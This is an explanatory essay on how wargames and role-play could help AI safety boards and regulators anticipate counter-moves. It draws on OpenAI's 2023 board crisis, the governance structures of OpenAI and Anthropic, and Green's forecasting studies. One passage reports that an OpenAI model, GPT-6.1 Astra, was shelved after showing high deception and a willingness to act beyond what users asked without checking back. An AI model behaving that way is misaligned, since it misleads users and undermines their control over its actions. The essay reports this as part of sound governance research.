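# Using wargames to test AI safety governance decisions before acting

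## What is a wargame, and which AI safety decisions could it test?

A wargame is an exercise in which people play parties with different aims, and each party's choices affect the situation the others face next. Armed forces have used wargames for about two centuries to train officers and test plans, and civilians have also used them for crises that involve no fighting. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, writes in the foreword to the Bundeswehr's wargaming handbook that the federal government's crisis team, which he led during the coronavirus pandemic, used the Prussian wargame method to think through the next wave of infections.

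The people who oversee AI developers have a planning problem of the same sort. A safety board, meaning any body inside or above an AI developer with formal power to halt, delay or set conditions on its work on safety grounds, can have the authority to make a decision and still fail to carry it through. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and how he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. A counter-move is an action that another party takes to block, reverse or profit from a decision. Regulators face counter-moves too. The practical question is whether a board or a regulator can foresee them by acting the decision out first.

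### Wargames, tabletop exercises and premortems

Definitions of a wargame differ mainly on whether it must involve war. Wargame Developments' *Wargaming*, a page by a British wargaming society, gives two definitions. Perla's, from 2011, describes a model of warfare without real forces, in which players on opposing sides affect events and are affected by them. Longley-Brown's, from 2019, requires only an adversarial situation whose outcome depends on the players' decisions, so a game set in a boardroom could qualify. NATO's wargaming handbook lists three elements: players who make decisions, friction from the game's mechanics (the delays, costs and failures that come between what a player wants and what happens), and feedback.

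In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their response to a written scenario, often with no live opponent. The organisers decide beforehand whether the scenario includes an event such as a wave of resignations. In a wargame, somebody plays the staff and decides during the game whether they resign. A premortem needs no opponent. The members of a group assume that their plan has already failed, and each writes down why.

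In one turn of a wargame, the safety committee of a fictional AI developer might consider withholding a finished model for three months. Small teams play the committee, the chief executive, the research staff, a cloud company that rents computers to the developer and lends it money, and a ministry that uses the developer's models.

1. **Brief.** Every team reads the same account of the situation, plus a private page with its own aims and worries. The cloud company's page mentions a large payment due in six weeks.
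2. **Private deliberation.** The teams talk in separate rooms, so the committee does not hear the staff discussing a walkout.
3. **Moves.** Each team hands in its action in writing. The committee announces the delay and gives no reasons. The chief executive tells the staff that the committee has misread the tests, the staff draft an open letter, the cloud company threatens to hold back its next loan, and the ministry waits.
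4. **Adjudication.** An umpire or a set of rules decides what follows from the moves. Here the umpire rules that six in ten researchers sign the letter and that the lender's threat reaches the press.
5. **Inject.** The organisers give the players new information: a rival has just released a comparable model.

The next turn opens with the committee facing a situation that its own silence helped to create.

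Adjudication is the weakest part of a game like this. The Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university, notes that designers now often assume a computer will enforce the rules, though people can still apply them by hand. But nobody has a table of odds for a revolt of AI researchers, so the "six in ten" is the umpire's judgement, and every later turn depends on it.

### Who can restrain an AI developer today

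OpenAI has two boards, one for the company that builds and sells its models and one for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions, and can halt a release even if it is allowed under OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests. According to Stokel-Walker, the chief executive or someone he designates still makes the routine decision that a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to step in to stop a release.

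The committee has twice formally requested a delay and met no pushback, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. He had earlier declined, in an interview reported by Fortune (2025), to say whether it had ever halted a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI, relays the testimony and says it found no public sign of any staff dedicated to the nonprofit's oversight of the company. Most directors sit on both the nonprofit's board and the company's. The attorney general of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, required at least two directors who serve only the nonprofit, and Kolter is one of them, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026, and he can attend the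 company's board meetings but not vote.

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, gives the equivalent role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees and arrangements meant to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The Trust elects and removes four of the seven directors. The seven founders hold 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else shareholders decide, including the other three board seats (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

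A single vacancy can erase that majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the Trust's four seats was empty in early October 2026, which left three directors on each side, and that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. The board's nominating committee can also refuse the Trust's choice of one "designated" director, or its decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct, and send the question to an employee vote, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

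The Trust's published powers over the models mostly let it obtain information and ask questions. Since April 2026 it can request outside review of the company's risk reports, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of policy changes. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI identifies one stronger power, which is that the board and the Trust must both approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, roughly the danger a model adds to what other developers' models already pose. These powers are part of a policy that Anthropic calls voluntary in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fifth version in under five months. It is unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no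 explicit requirement to defer to the board. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, on terms that were still undisclosed in late October. Anyone designing a wargame about Anthropic would have to write their own rule for this decision, and it might not match the real one.

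Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observed in the *International AI Safety Report* that most AI risk management was still voluntary in February 2026, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn parts of it into law. The European Union has gone furthest towards a power to stop a model. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, to demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it, with fines for refusal. California's SB 53 is a disclosure law by comparison. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, but the law creates no power to block a release.

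### The decisions, and who can respond to them

Four kinds of decision come up repeatedly in AI safety governance. They differ in who makes them and, more importantly for a wargame, in who can act to counter them.

| Decision | Who takes it | Who can respond | Their main levers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model | A safety committee or board | Management, staff, investors, suppliers of computing power, customers | Dismissing safety staff, resignation, open letters, withholding loans or computing power, moving contracts to a rival |
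| Removing an executive | The company's board | The executive, staff, investors, business partners | Mass resignation, job offers from a partner, withheld funding, lawsuits |
| Ordering a model withdrawn | A regulator | The developer, businesses that depend on the model, the developer's home government | Lawsuits, slow compliance, leaving the market, lobbying, trade pressure |
| Acting against a developer the state has backed | A regulator or safety board | Ministries and armed forces that fund or use the developer, legislators, the developer itself | Government contracts and subsidies, laws that override the decision, cuts to the regulator's budget or mandate |

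Voting rights are a poor guide to these levers. Amazon and Google hold a class of Anthropic stock with almost no votes, and Lichtenberg quotes the company's filing as saying that public shareholders generally cannot change the outcome of any vote. Yet *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google had agreed to provide a further $20 billion on conditions, of which $10 billion remained after it bought shares at the listing. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to finance the payments for it, and now owns about $1 billion of Anthropic stock. Anthropic has also disclosed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). Unless the contracts provide otherwise, that rent is due whether or not the company releases a model, so a board that withholds one is also making a decision about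 its creditors, even if none of them says anything.

Investors can probably put less pressure on Anthropic and OpenAI through lawsuits than they could on an ordinary company. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests with the public good. This gives directors some protection when they put safety ahead of profit.

Staff can do more than quit. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 petition on slowing AI development. The three were safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, and they addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. They say the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but it suggests that management could counter staff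 pressure with dismissals. A board could easily overlook that move, because a committee of part-time directors learns about risks largely from the employees whom management can fire.

Developers can respond to a regulator without defying it. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new framework to comply with SB 53 and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the company's older safety policy because it largely covers models released to outsiders, while the older policy also covers models used internally. Since developers are penalized for breaking their published frameworks, they have a reason to promise less. They could also relocate. The California Attorney General secured 21 days' notice before OpenAI's nonprofit agrees to move either headquarters out of the state. The document containing that term opens by praising the jobs and the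 billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to California.

Restraint may not always provoke a fight, since Kolter's two delays went uncontested. The public does not know how long those delays lasted or what losses they caused, so they are weak evidence of whether a long, public delay would be contested.

### Four things an exercise might achieve

People who recommend wargames often promise several benefits at once. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* applies the method to education and training, planning, and executive decisions. *Different Wargames for Different Purposes* (Selway, 2025), a presentation by a British defence wargaming trainer, tells users to match the type of game to the question. A safety board or regulator needs to distinguish between four possible benefits.

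*Prediction* means naming the most likely response. The invented committee wants to know whether the researchers will sign a letter, resign, or complain but carry on. The test is how closely the wargame's prediction matches what the real parties later did, compared with a forecast made by just reading and thinking about the situation (unaided judgement).

*Widening* means adding responses, such as the lender's threat, that nobody had considered. A game can do this well and still predict badly. If the players come up with fifteen counter-moves and the real one is among those they thought unlikely, the committee still has the chance to prepare for it. And even if a method picks the right answer from a short list, that doesn't show whether it would have put that answer on the list.

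*Changing the plan* means that the committee does something different after the game, such as publishing its reasons or talking to the lender first. An accurate forecast that nobody uses does not change the plan. A changed plan is not necessarily better, since a vivid game built on a mistaken ruling can lead a board to abandon a sound decision.

*Practice* means carrying out the decision faster and with fewer mistakes because the people involved have done it before. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that in an AI crisis people may be having critical conversations for the first time, or without knowing how the other parties reason. Rehearsal could help with both problems even if the scenario never happens. Mengesha also prefers plans that hold up across many possible futures to plans that rest on one forecast. That preference supports using wargames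 for widening and practice, but it isn't evidence that wargames are accurate.

Each of these benefits therefore needs its own evidence. Participants may report that an exercise taught them a great deal even if it predicted nothing, and role-players may forecast decisions well in an experiment even if a board would not act on the forecast.

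## What happened when OpenAI's board removed its chief executive?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back on Tuesday 21 November. The episode is unusually well documented for a boardroom fight, because the law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board, and several participants later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and "did not anticipate that its actions would destabilize the Company".

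The dismissal is an imperfect model for a safety decision, because WilmerHale attributed it to a breakdown of trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Safety oversight was still among the complaints. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe him (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

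### Five days of moves and counter-moves

On the Friday, four directors removed Altman as chief executive and took both him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, off the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. In a public statement, they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Several senior employees quit at once, according to Gizmodo's *Former OpenAI Exec Explains Why He Tried to Do a Coup*.

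If Altman's account is right, some directors began to waver within a day. He said at Davos in January 2024 that he had not thought of returning until board members called him on the Saturday morning (Pringle, 2024, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*). At some point he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. She replied, "Sam this is very bad", and the exchange became evidence at the trial (Fortune, 2026).

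The executives then met the directors and told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever, questioned by Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers on 1 October 2025, recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic that weekend and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever did not know which side had approached the other first. He remembered a call on which Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, were excited but raised practical obstacles, and he said the talks were extremely brief. He was very unhappy with the idea, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive".

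By Monday morning, more than 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had a job for each of them. They accused the board of offering no evidence against Altman, negotiating in bad faith and being willing to destroy the company (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). Eventually 738 of about 770 employees signed. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed, and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

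Microsoft had reportedly invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. It hired Altman and offered to match the pay of anyone who followed him, according to Pringle. Because Microsoft could employ all the staff, it had more to offer them than investors who could only complain or withhold money. Its offer made the staff's threat to resign much more believable, although Altman pointed out that a mass resignation would still have wiped out their equity, which was most of the wealth many of them had.

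On Tuesday the board gave in and let Altman return. At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included removing the old board and vetting the new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (California Insider, 2026). The staff did not get everything they had demanded. D'Angelo was still a director in March 2024, when Altman regained his own seat on the board.

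### What the board expected

During the deposition, a lawyer read Sutskever a newspaper article's claim that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer. Sutskever said he hadn't expected them to cheer, but he hadn't expected them to "feel strongly either way" either. Asked why, he said only that this was what he had thought. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience in board matters. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, was gentler, telling reporters that the directors had acted in good faith and "didn't anticipate some of the instability", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

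The directors had thought hard about one opponent, Altman. Sutskever had considered removing him for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible until a series of departures left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The independent directors then asked Sutskever for supporting material, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. He kept it from Altman because he believed that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because of what he described as a generalized concern about leaks.

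The majority was also fragile. Toner had published an article in October 2023 that criticised OpenAI, and Sutskever testified that he and Altman had discussed her leaving the board and that he had supported the idea at least once. If she had left, the board might no longer have had the votes to remove Altman. This may help explain why the board hurried, although Sutskever did not give it as a reason.

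Secrecy protected the plan from Altman, but it also kept the directors from consulting the people whose reaction would decide the outcome. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever did not talk to the other executives and staff whom the memo named as possible witnesses, and said that doing so "didn't occur" to him. He told the lawyers that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge.

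Even firsthand knowledge of people's grievances might have misled him, because an executive's opinion of the boss is a poor guide to what they will do when the company seems about to collapse. Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had been "creating chaos" and saying opposite things to different people, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She had supplied the evidence against Altman, yet within three days she was the first to sign the letter demanding his return.

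### Was this board unusual?

The answer is probably no, if business managers are a fair comparison. In *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, Montgomery, Moore and Urbany (2005) studied how often managers consider how rivals will respond to their decisions. The 2003 working-paper version gives the numbers.

In the first of their three studies, business students who did not know the study's purpose interviewed 101 managers who had recently changed a price or launched a product. The students asked what the managers had considered at the time and what they would ask themselves if they faced a similar decision now. In the second, 47 executives in a competitive business simulation listed the factors they would weigh in three decisions. Coders then counted the people who mentioned rivals' reactions.

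| Setting | Decision | Mentioned rivals' future reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Looking back at a real decision | New product | 2% |
| | Price change | 5% |
| Looking ahead to a similar decision | New product | 5% |
| | Price change | 18% |
| Business simulation | Choosing a market | 4% |
| | Raising the advertising budget | 0% |
| | Cutting the price | 17% |

Overall, 6% mentioned rivals' reactions, while 89% mentioned internal matters such as costs and 82% mentioned customers. In the third study, 96 other executives rated these results as plausible (7.3 out of 10 on average) and offered explanations. About 90% said internal factors mattered more, 81% pointed to the firm's culture, and 58% said uncertainty about rivals could not be resolved. Only about 12% said the information was hard to get. The managers seem to skip thinking about rivals' reactions mainly because they expect little from it.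 If boards are similar, making wargames cheap won't be enough to get boards to use them.

The method counts only what people bring up unprompted, so it misses managers who thought about reactions but did not mention them. It also covers reactions from rival firms, not from employees or investors. Ignoring reactions can be sensible, too. Montgomery and colleagues cite two studies in which the most common response to a competitor's move was no response. It was therefore not absurd for Sutskever to start by expecting indifference. But the research measured whether managers considered reactions, and Sutskever did predict how the staff would react, but wrongly.

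### Would an exercise have helped?

Every step looks inevitable in hindsight, so it is fairer to consider what someone could have said about each counter-move on 16 November, the day before the dismissal.

| Counter-move | Facts available on 16 November | Could players have raised it? |
|---|---|---|
| Executives demand Altman's return and some resign | The directors planned no warning for senior staff | Yes, it is a common response to a sudden dismissal |
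| Microsoft sides with Altman | It had billions invested and would get no advance notice | Yes |
| Microsoft offers jobs to the entire staff | It had the money and a strong interest in keeping the team together | Possibly, if someone played Microsoft and looked for a way to help the staff |
| Nearly all the staff threaten to leave | Many had most of their wealth in OpenAI equity | The threat, yes; more than nine in ten signing, probably not |
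| Murati and Sutskever change sides | Both had complained about Altman | Unlikely, since the evidence pointed the other way |
| The directors explore a merger with Anthropic | Anthropic was a rival that might gain from the turmoil | Only if the organisers had included Anthropic |

The first two rows are enough to fault the board. Even without a forecast of 738 signatures, a guess that a third of the researchers might resign would have justified much the same preparation: evidence the board could show the staff, a call to Microsoft before the announcement, and an interim chief executive whose support the directors had tested.

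An exercise might also have exposed a disagreement inside the board. Sutskever testified that in some extreme circumstances Toner could be right that destroying OpenAI fitted its mission, but that his own answer at that point was "definitely" no. The two directors had acted together to remove Altman, but it seems they hadn't settled how much damage they would accept to keep him out. A premortem could have revealed this even if everyone misjudged the staff, because somebody would have had to describe a scenario in which the company was falling apart and the directors disagreed about whether to stop.

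A wargame might well have failed to predict how the staff would react. To keep the plan secret, the directors would have had to play the game among themselves, perhaps with a lawyer. Sutskever was the obvious choice to play the employees because he was the only one of the four who worked with them every day, but he thought they would not much care. The other directors could have accepted his mistaken view, believing they had examined it carefully. An outsider who had lived through a similar revolt might have done better, but each extra player would have increased the risk of a leak. An exercise would probably still have improved the announcement and the preparations, but it is much less certain that it would have kept Altman out.

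### Foresight or leverage

A rival explanation is that the directors lacked leverage, so foresight would have made little difference. Even if they had predicted every move in the table, Microsoft could still have hired the staff, and the staff could still have left. Altman said at Davos that the board "did have all of the power". That was true on the Friday, but by the Monday the board's legal power to decide who ran OpenAI was of little use, because it could not make anybody work there.

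The two explanations, lack of leverage and lack of foresight, overlap because a board that expects to lose can choose a different move. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. An inquiry could have given them evidence to show the employees, who complained in their letter that they had seen none. It would also have warned Altman, which the directors feared. Even so, they went into the confrontation with a memo that rested heavily on one executive's account, and Sutskever conceded that some of what he thought he knew was secondhand. Lack of leverage seems to better explain why they lost, while lack of foresight explains why they didn't try to build leverage first.

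Each party behaved reasonably from its own point of view, and anyone playing one of them in an exercise would need to be able to argue its side. The directors believed they could not trust what their chief executive told them, and no board can oversee a company without that trust. Toner testified that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). A former director who had voted for the removal described a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion and that their public statement was accurate.

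The staff had that short statement, no evidence, and a sudden threat to their work and savings. WilmerHale later gave them some support by concluding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman testified that he had not tried to deceive the board and that he felt bad about the misunderstandings. Microsoft, an investor, had billions of dollars at risk and learned of the decision too late to influence it. Its job offer would have preserved much of the team whichever side won. Musk alleged that Microsoft had helped to engineer events to entrench itself. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*), but the case concerned OpenAI's change from a charity into a business, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

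### When a customer responds, and when nobody revolts

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, the party responding was a government customer. Anthropic had refused to lift its limits on military use of its models, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's Mythos model and affirmed the ban on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Semafor mentions the ban in connection with scrutiny of the model's capabilities, so the dispute over limits may not be the only reason for it.

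A customer's refusal to buy is one of the easiest counter-moves to foresee, but it is harder to judge how long a government will keep it up. OpenAI's staff and directors had to settle within days, before the company collapsed, whereas a defence ministry that can buy from another developer doesn't face that pressure. An exercise that stopped after a week of game time would show the ban but miss the months of lost business that followed. The exercise would also need someone to play the rival developers, who stand to gain the contracts.

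No staff letter or investor ultimatum is known to have followed OpenAI's decision to shelve a model in September 2026, which went very differently from its board's decision in 2023. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said publicly that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

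Investors had already reacted to the prospect of restraint two weeks earlier. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had joined other industry leaders that month in calling for slower AI development (The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). AI stocks fell in response, and shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, dropped as much as 13% in a day. Yet SoftBank also secured an $11.87 billion loan to fund its investment in OpenAI, more than the $10 billion it had sought (Stanciuc's *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (2026)).

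The shelving differed from the events of 2023 in several ways. The company's own researchers had raised the concerns, management supported the decision, and a senior employee gave specific reasons for it on the day the news broke. Altman kept his job. OpenAI had also begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a new model to sell. Any of these differences could explain the calm, but we can't tell which did from a single case. The most useful variation for an exercise designer to try is probably one that neither case provides, in which a safety board withholds a model over the chief executive's objection and has good evidence that it is willing to publish.

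## How well does role-playing predict what other parties will do?

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, has produced most of the evidence on this question. He asked people to forecast decisions in real disputes that had already ended. Some only read about a dispute and picked the most likely outcome. Others acted it out, each playing one of the people involved, and Green counted the decision their group reached as its forecast. He calls this role-playing method simulated interaction. It is simpler than a wargame, with no umpire, no injects and usually one sitting. His results are therefore evidence about what players do when they face each other, but provide very little evidence about an umpire's rulings.

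Averaged over eight disputes, the role-players were right 62% of the time, where guessing would have scored 28%.

### How Green ran the experiments

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) used six conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a pay claim by American football players and an investment decision at British Steel. The descriptions were short, and Green or his colleague J. Scott Armstrong disguised most of them so participants would not recognise the conflicts. Each description came with a list of possible decisions, including the one the real parties made.

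Three groups worked from this material. The first, mostly students, used unaided judgement to pick the decision they thought most likely. The second were experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Green emailed 558 addresses, and 21 game theorists sent back at least one forecast. They had a median of about six years' experience and spent nearly 40 minutes on each conflict.

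The third set, again mostly students, role-played the conflicts. Each player received a role and adopted it before reading about the conflict. That order probably matters. In an experiment Green cites, people who knew which side of a lawsuit they would represent interpreted identical papers in that side's favour, much as real parties do. The players then formed groups with one person per role, put on name badges and introduced themselves in character. They arranged meetings and could talk privately beforehand. In the nurses' dispute, union and management had 30 minutes to settle before they had to accept a mediator, because a new employment law had just imposed something similar on the real parties. Most groups played for 30 to 60 minutes. If they ran out of time, each player wrote down the decision the group would probably have reached.

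In 2002 the unaided forecasters were right 28% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the role-players 64%.

The game theorists were more accurate than the unaided forecasters only because of one case, Panalba Drug Policy, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. The game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84% of the time, and the role-players 76%. But nobody played the consumers, so the board had no opponent. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) argued that role-playing is meant for conflicts in which the parties interact, and recalculated the averages without Panalba. The game theorists' accuracy fell to 28%, no better than guessing, while the role-players' stayed at 61%.

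Green accepted the point and left Panalba out of *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), which added three new conflicts. He also marked one ambiguous answer in an older case as half right instead of right. These changes explain why the game theorists' average accuracy fell from 37% in the first paper to 31% in the second, while the role-players' hardly changed.

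| Conflict | Decision to forecast | Guessing | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-play (number of groups) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists Protest | What a government would concede to artists occupying a gallery | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% (14) |
| 55% Pay Plan | Whether football players would strike, and for how long | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% (10) |
| Distribution Channel | Whether a supermarket chain would agree to sell appliances in a new way | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% (12) |
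| Telco Takeover | How a hostile bid for a telephone company would end | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% (10) |
| Zenith Investment | How many new plants a steelmaker would buy | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% (17) |
| Personal Grievance | How mediation over an employee's pay grade would end | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% (10) |
| Water Dispute | Whether Iraq would attack or Syria would release more river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% (10) |
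| Nurses Dispute | What nurses and hospital managers would settle for | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% (22) |
| **Average** | | **28%** | **31%** | **31%** | **62%** |

Role-players beat both other groups in every row. Green also asked five people to rate how useful each possible answer would have been to someone planning ahead, since a forecast that is nearly right can still help. On a scale of 0 to 10, the role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6, the game theorists' 4.3 and random picks 4.1.

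### The disputes closest to a boardroom

Telco Takeover is the case most like a fight over an AI developer. In 2001 CenturyTel, a regional telephone company, offered to sell its mobile business to Alltel, a larger company. Alltel declined, then bid for all of CenturyTel at 40% above its share price. CenturyTel's chairman, managers and staff all owned shares. The board resisted the bid, and Alltel appealed directly to outside shareholders. Alltel eventually bought the mobile business it had first turned down.

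None of the seven game theorists foresaw this. Four of the ten role-playing groups did, which was better than anyone else managed. But ten groups guessing at random among four options would get at least four right about 22% of the time, so the case most like a corporate control fight provides only weak evidence that role-playing works in such fights.

Zenith Investment offers firmer support, and it resembles a different problem, predicting how a company's senior people will decide when they disagree. Groups of ten students played the policy committee of a steelmaker under political pressure to buy expensive new technology. The real committee bought two plants, and ten of the 17 groups made the same decision. Guessing would produce a result that good only about 3% of the time. More than half the game theorists expected the company to buy none. In some groups, Green assigned roles by ability,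 with "natural leaders" as chairman and students good at numbers as finance director or chief planner. Those groups did about as well as the rest (five right out of eight, against five out of nine).

In the football dispute, nearly nine in ten game theorists expected a strike, but they split evenly over whether it would be short, medium or long. The strike lasted most of the regular season, as six of the ten role-playing groups had forecast. A board facing angry staff can likewise easily guess that people will object and still have no idea how long they will hold out. The nurses' dispute was easier for everyone. Green used experienced negotiators, managers and mediators in two of the groups for that dispute. Both groups argued for an hour and a half without settling, but when he asked how the dispute would have ended, both picked the real outcome.

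The conflicts Green chose were all between small numbers of decision-makers, and a few students can represent a union's negotiators fairly well. A staff revolt like the one at OpenAI depends on hundreds of people who are each watching what their colleagues do, and nobody has shown that one or two people playing "the staff" can reproduce that. Role-playing did worst on the artists' occupation, the conflict most like a mass protest, but that conflict also had the longest list of options, which could explain the poor result.

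### Would experts do just as well?

A board could consult specialists instead of role-playing. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts of the same eight disputes from specialists in conflict, forecasting or the relevant field, such as industrial relations. The specialists were right 32% of the time, compared with 29% for students. Those with less than five years' experience of managing conflicts did slightly better (36%) than those with more (29%).

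This finding covers only experts who did not know the parties. Green had usually changed the parties' names, so the experts could not use what they might have known about a particular chairman or union leader. Someone who has negotiated with Microsoft for years may well forecast what Microsoft will do better than a student can, although Ilya Sutskever misjudged OpenAI's staff after working with them for years.

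Experts predict decisions better when they have to work from precedents. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested a method for making them do so. Each expert lists as many similar past cases as they can, notes how each resembles and differs from the present one, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each past case's outcome to one of the decisions possible in the present case. The organiser then takes the outcome of the highest-rated case as the forecast, even if the expert would have predicted something else. These forecasts were right 46% of the time. Accuracy was 60% among experts who could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one, though that figure is based on only 23 forecasts.

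The results supported the rule against hunches. In the 22 instances where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, whereas following the analogies would have been right 45% of the time. Working with colleagues did not improve accuracy.

Structured analogies need no actors, and experts working alone took a median of half an hour, so a board could easily use them alongside role-playing. But there are few good precedents for restraining an AI developer. The dismissal of Sam Altman suggests there would be a revolt, while OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests there would be calm, so the forecast would depend on which one the expert rated as more similar. Analogies were also unreliable in the takeover case, where only one of 12 forecasts was right.

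The simplest alternative is for directors to imagine themselves in the other side's position, which is common advice. Green and Armstrong tested it in *Role Thinking* (2011) on nine conflicts, with 27 postgraduate students at a naval school and 103 undergraduates. The naval students were right 31% of the time and the undergraduates 33%, again close to guessing. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. The most likely explanation is that a person thinking alone cannot follow a long chain of offers, refusals and changes of mind, while people in a room produce that chain by reacting to one another. If that is right, a board learns almost nothing about what the staff will do by asking each director to "consider how the staff will feel".

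### What repeated runs add

At 62% accuracy, a board relying on a single role-play would be wrong more than a third of the time. Green had at least ten groups play each conflict. The groups' most common answer was right in seven of the eight conflicts, all except the artists' protest. The game theorists' most common answer was right in three.

The arithmetic of majorities helps to explain the improvement. Suppose that 11 groups play independently and each has a 60% chance of reaching the right decision. The chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

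C(11, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(11 − *k*),

where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* groups out of 11. A correct majority needs at least six. Adding the chances for six, seven and so on up to 11 gives 22.1% + 23.6% + 17.7% + 8.9% + 2.7% + 0.4%, or about 75%. With only three groups it would be 65%.

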